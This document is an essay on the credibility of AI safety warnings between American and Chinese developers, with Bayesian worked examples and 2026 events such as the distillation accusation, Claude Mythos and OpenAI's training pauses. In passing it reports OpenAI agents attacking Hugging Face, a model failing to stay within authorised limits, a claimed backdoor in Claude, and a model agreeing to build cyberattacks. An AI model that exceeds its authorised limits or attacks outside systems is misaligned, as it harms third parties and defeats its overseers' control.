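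Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real. It expects an American rival to warn it 80% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 200, and the rival would give 160 true warnings. In the other 800, it would give 240 false ones. Since 160 of the 400 warnings would be true, a warning raises the developer's estimate from 20% to 40%.

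Now suppose the sender also accepts a loss that it would rarely accept without a real danger. If this cuts the rate of false warnings to 5%, only 40 warnings are false, and the estimate rises to 80%.

| Type of warning | True warnings | False warnings | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the sender nothing | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Comes with a costly act | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Comes with a costly act that also deters half of the honest senders | 80 | 40 | 67% |

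The recipient's initial belief also matters. A developer that started with a probability of 5% would raise it to only 12% after a warning that required no sacrifice from the sender, and to 46% after one that did.

### What makes a warning more convincing

A company that pauses its own work when it sends a warning loses money and time, so a company that only wanted to slow its rival would seldom pause. But outsiders can't easily see whether a company has stopped a training run, and the company might have paused for another reason, such as a lawsuit.

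A test that the recipient can repeat is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the sender's honesty. It works best on the recipient's own model. Chinese developers can't openly use Claude or GPT, and American agencies have advised companies to alter their models' answers to anyone they suspect of copying the models. A Chinese engineer who checked an American finding by sending an American model thousands of questions might get false answers.

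Confirmation by a third country helps if its evaluators do their own tests. Suppose an institute confirms 80% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones. Of the 400 free warnings in the example, it would confirm 128 true and 24 false ones, so a confirmed warning would be right 84% of the time. If the institute only repeated what the Americans had told it, its support would add nothing. A Chinese developer might suspect Britain's institute of doing that, since it works closely with CAISI, and would probably see Singapore as more neutral.

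### The distillation accusation

Both countries had fresh reasons for distrust by the time of the September summit. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got round geographic bans by using resellers called "transfer stations" and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

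The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the scale of the copying and the violations of terms of use. They claim that copying is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry responded by calling the claims groundless, saying that many AI companies use distillation, and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly.

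At least one detail in the agencies' account looks wrong. They say GPT-5 was among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so it can't have been used to train the original R1, though it might have been used for a later version of V3. This doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but a DeepSeek engineer who spotted it would have an excuse to dismiss the rest, and perhaps the next American safety warning as well.

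The accusation also affects how Americans would read a warning from China. A company that believes Moonshot stole from it will be slow to trust a warning from Moonshot. Yet the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If they are right, a strange behaviour in Kimi might have come from Claude, so Anthropic would have a particular reason to investigate it.

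### What China made of the calls to slow down

Four days after the accusation, Amodei published the essay urging developers to slow down and saying that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". He also wanted tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation. For a Chinese reader, this was a clear example of a warning from someone who would gain if China fell behind.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the essay fearmongering. China Daily, a state newspaper, described Altman and Musk's support for Amodei as "a coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

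*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism more often than rejection outside official statements. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown would work. In conversation, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing development as one response.

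In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered their statements, but the Chinese government didn't comment. It attacked the idea only when Amodei combined it with criticism of the Communist Party and demands for export controls. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the party will always respond to the attack and not the proposal. This is only one comparison, and Amodei's essay also got far more attention than the earlier statements, but it suggests that American developers should keep geopolitics out of safety warnings.

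A politer message might not have changed China's behaviour. In July, before Amodei's essay, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that China sees calls to slow down as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which also relays Su's remarks.

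In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who believe that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who don't are both trying to contain China. No American action could change this view, because anyone who holds it would expect Americans to behave the same way whether or not the danger was real. In the example, a warning is then equally likely in either case, so the estimate stays at 20%.

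In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua (2026) argued in May that if each side treats every advance in AI as a loss for the other, safety cooperation becomes hardest when both need it most. She blamed Washington's talk of a race, and by September she also faulted Beijing for not saying what it wanted from the official dialogue. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that an incident-reporting system needs only shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. That seems right for an incident the recipient can check in its own logs, but less so for a rival company's internal test result.

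### A Chinese warning about Claude

Americans have the same reasons to discount Chinese warnings. Xiao reports that the China National Vulnerability Database, an official register of software flaws, announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. It is unclear how Anthropic responded.

An American reader might dismiss the warning because Alibaba sells competing models and Beijing would like Chinese companies to use them. Alibaba's ban on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, makes the warning more believable than criticism alone would, because Alibaba probably gave up a tool its engineers like. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* describes Chinese programmers as fans of Claude Code, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". But Alibaba may have wanted to please regulators, or to distance itself from claims that it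 was copying Claude. Technical details that Anthropic could check would be more convincing than the ban.

### How China responded to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model publicly because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave limited access to a group of large American companies and the Linux Foundation for defensive work. This decision was costly, because Anthropic could have sold the model more widely. Anthropic also gave evidence that outsiders could examine, including a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program whose code is public.

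Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's warning about Mythos. ChinaTalk found "slightly-grudging esteem" and few people loudly doubting what the model could do. The technology outlet GeekPark defended Anthropic's decision. One translated commentator was more cynical, remarking that "collecting protection money makes money too".

Officials and their advisers also took the model seriously. In May the state-linked think tank CICIR cited Mythos as an example of fast-growing AI risk, according to AI Safety in China. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes the September article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, as rare. Chen warned that models like Mythos put China's critical infrastructure at risk because they could find flaws at scale and carry out complex hacks.

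Their actions were consistent with that belief, but not what an American safety researcher would have hoped for. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Chinese security firms and leading universities were building AI agents and training specialists for defence and attack. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cites unnamed sources who said that officials saw Mythos as a potential weapon and asked why Anthropic was denying it to China. The officials were also drawing up sanctions they could use if Washington punished Chinese AI companies.

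In its announcement, Anthropic warned that AI had reached a dangerous level of cyber skill and said that a developer with such a model should restrict it. Chinese officials clearly accepted the first point, and there is some evidence that they considered the second. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that they met with Alibaba and ByteDance in the summer to discuss locking down access to models, though those talks were at least partly about preventing theft.

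Z.ai did the opposite in June, announcing that it would release its most advanced model with open weights after the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and the related model Fable. Thorbecke, in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*, quotes Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie as saying that "science should be global". The timing suggests that the model was GLM-5.2, which later agreed to all ten CAISI tasks that involved building cyberattacks. Z.ai was reacting to the government's order, not Anthropic's original decision, but it plainly saw the restriction as a commercial opportunity.

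### How China responded to OpenAI's pauses

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

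There seems to be no public Chinese response to the shelved release. Altman and Amodei wrote that their companies had slowed internal development, which Altman said had been a real competitive disadvantage. The closest thing to a Chinese response to these pauses came at a forum in Hong Kong in December. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, answered that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

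Altman had described the kind of sacrifice that should make a warning credible, but it doesn't seem to have worked, likely in part because nobody outside OpenAI could measure the slowdown or what the company gave up. OpenAI also had other reasons to pause, because its agents had just attacked another company and officials were asking questions. A recipient could reasonably think that OpenAI would have paused even if Chinese developers faced no similar danger.

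The Chinese speakers did accept some of the narrower points. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. But they were academics and government advisers, so their views don't show how engineers at Alibaba or DeepSeek reacted. No leading Chinese developer seems to have announced a similar pause.

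### Believing a warning without acting on it

A Chinese developer that believed an American warning might still struggle to act on it. DeepSeek has far fewer employees than Anthropic, and there are no reliable public figures for how many people work on safety at Chinese developers. Alibaba and Z.ai were still setting up evaluation teams in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment notes that export controls leave Chinese researchers with far less computing power than American ones. Safety tests and retraining use the same chips as new models, so a company short of chips gives up more when it repeats a training run. Low prices may also leave less money for safety work. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its latest model permanent.

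One advantage for China is that its regulators already require developers to register and test their models, so they could order every company to check for the reported fault. That would help a developer that believed a warning but feared its competitors would ignore it.

American developers have more people and chips, but they have also carried on after warnings. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff let a test continue despite a security alarm. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress observed that OpenAI and another developer had backed a coordinated slowdown but neither had begun a formal pause. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was narrower and came after its agents had done damage.

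Competition with China is part of the reason. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Without one, policymakers can always say that the lead is too small to act on a warning, even a convincing one.

A developer is more likely to act on a warning if the sender asks for little. Suppose a company would lose 10 units by delaying a model, but the delay would prevent a loss of 20 if the danger is real. The delay is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of danger is above 50%. A warning that the sender loses nothing by sending, and that brings the company's estimate to 40%, doesn't justify the delay.

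Suppose instead that the company can run a reliable test for 0.5 units and delay only if the test finds the fault. If the danger is real, the company gains 20 − 10 = 10 units, minus the 0.5 units for the test. The test is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

| Chance that the danger is real | Gain from delaying at once | Gain from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −7.6 | 0.7 |
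| 40% | −2 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 |

Even the sceptical developer who was only 12% confident after a free warning should run the test. Asking for a test also makes the sender look less suspicious, because an American company gains almost nothing if Moonshot's engineers spend an afternoon checking their download server.
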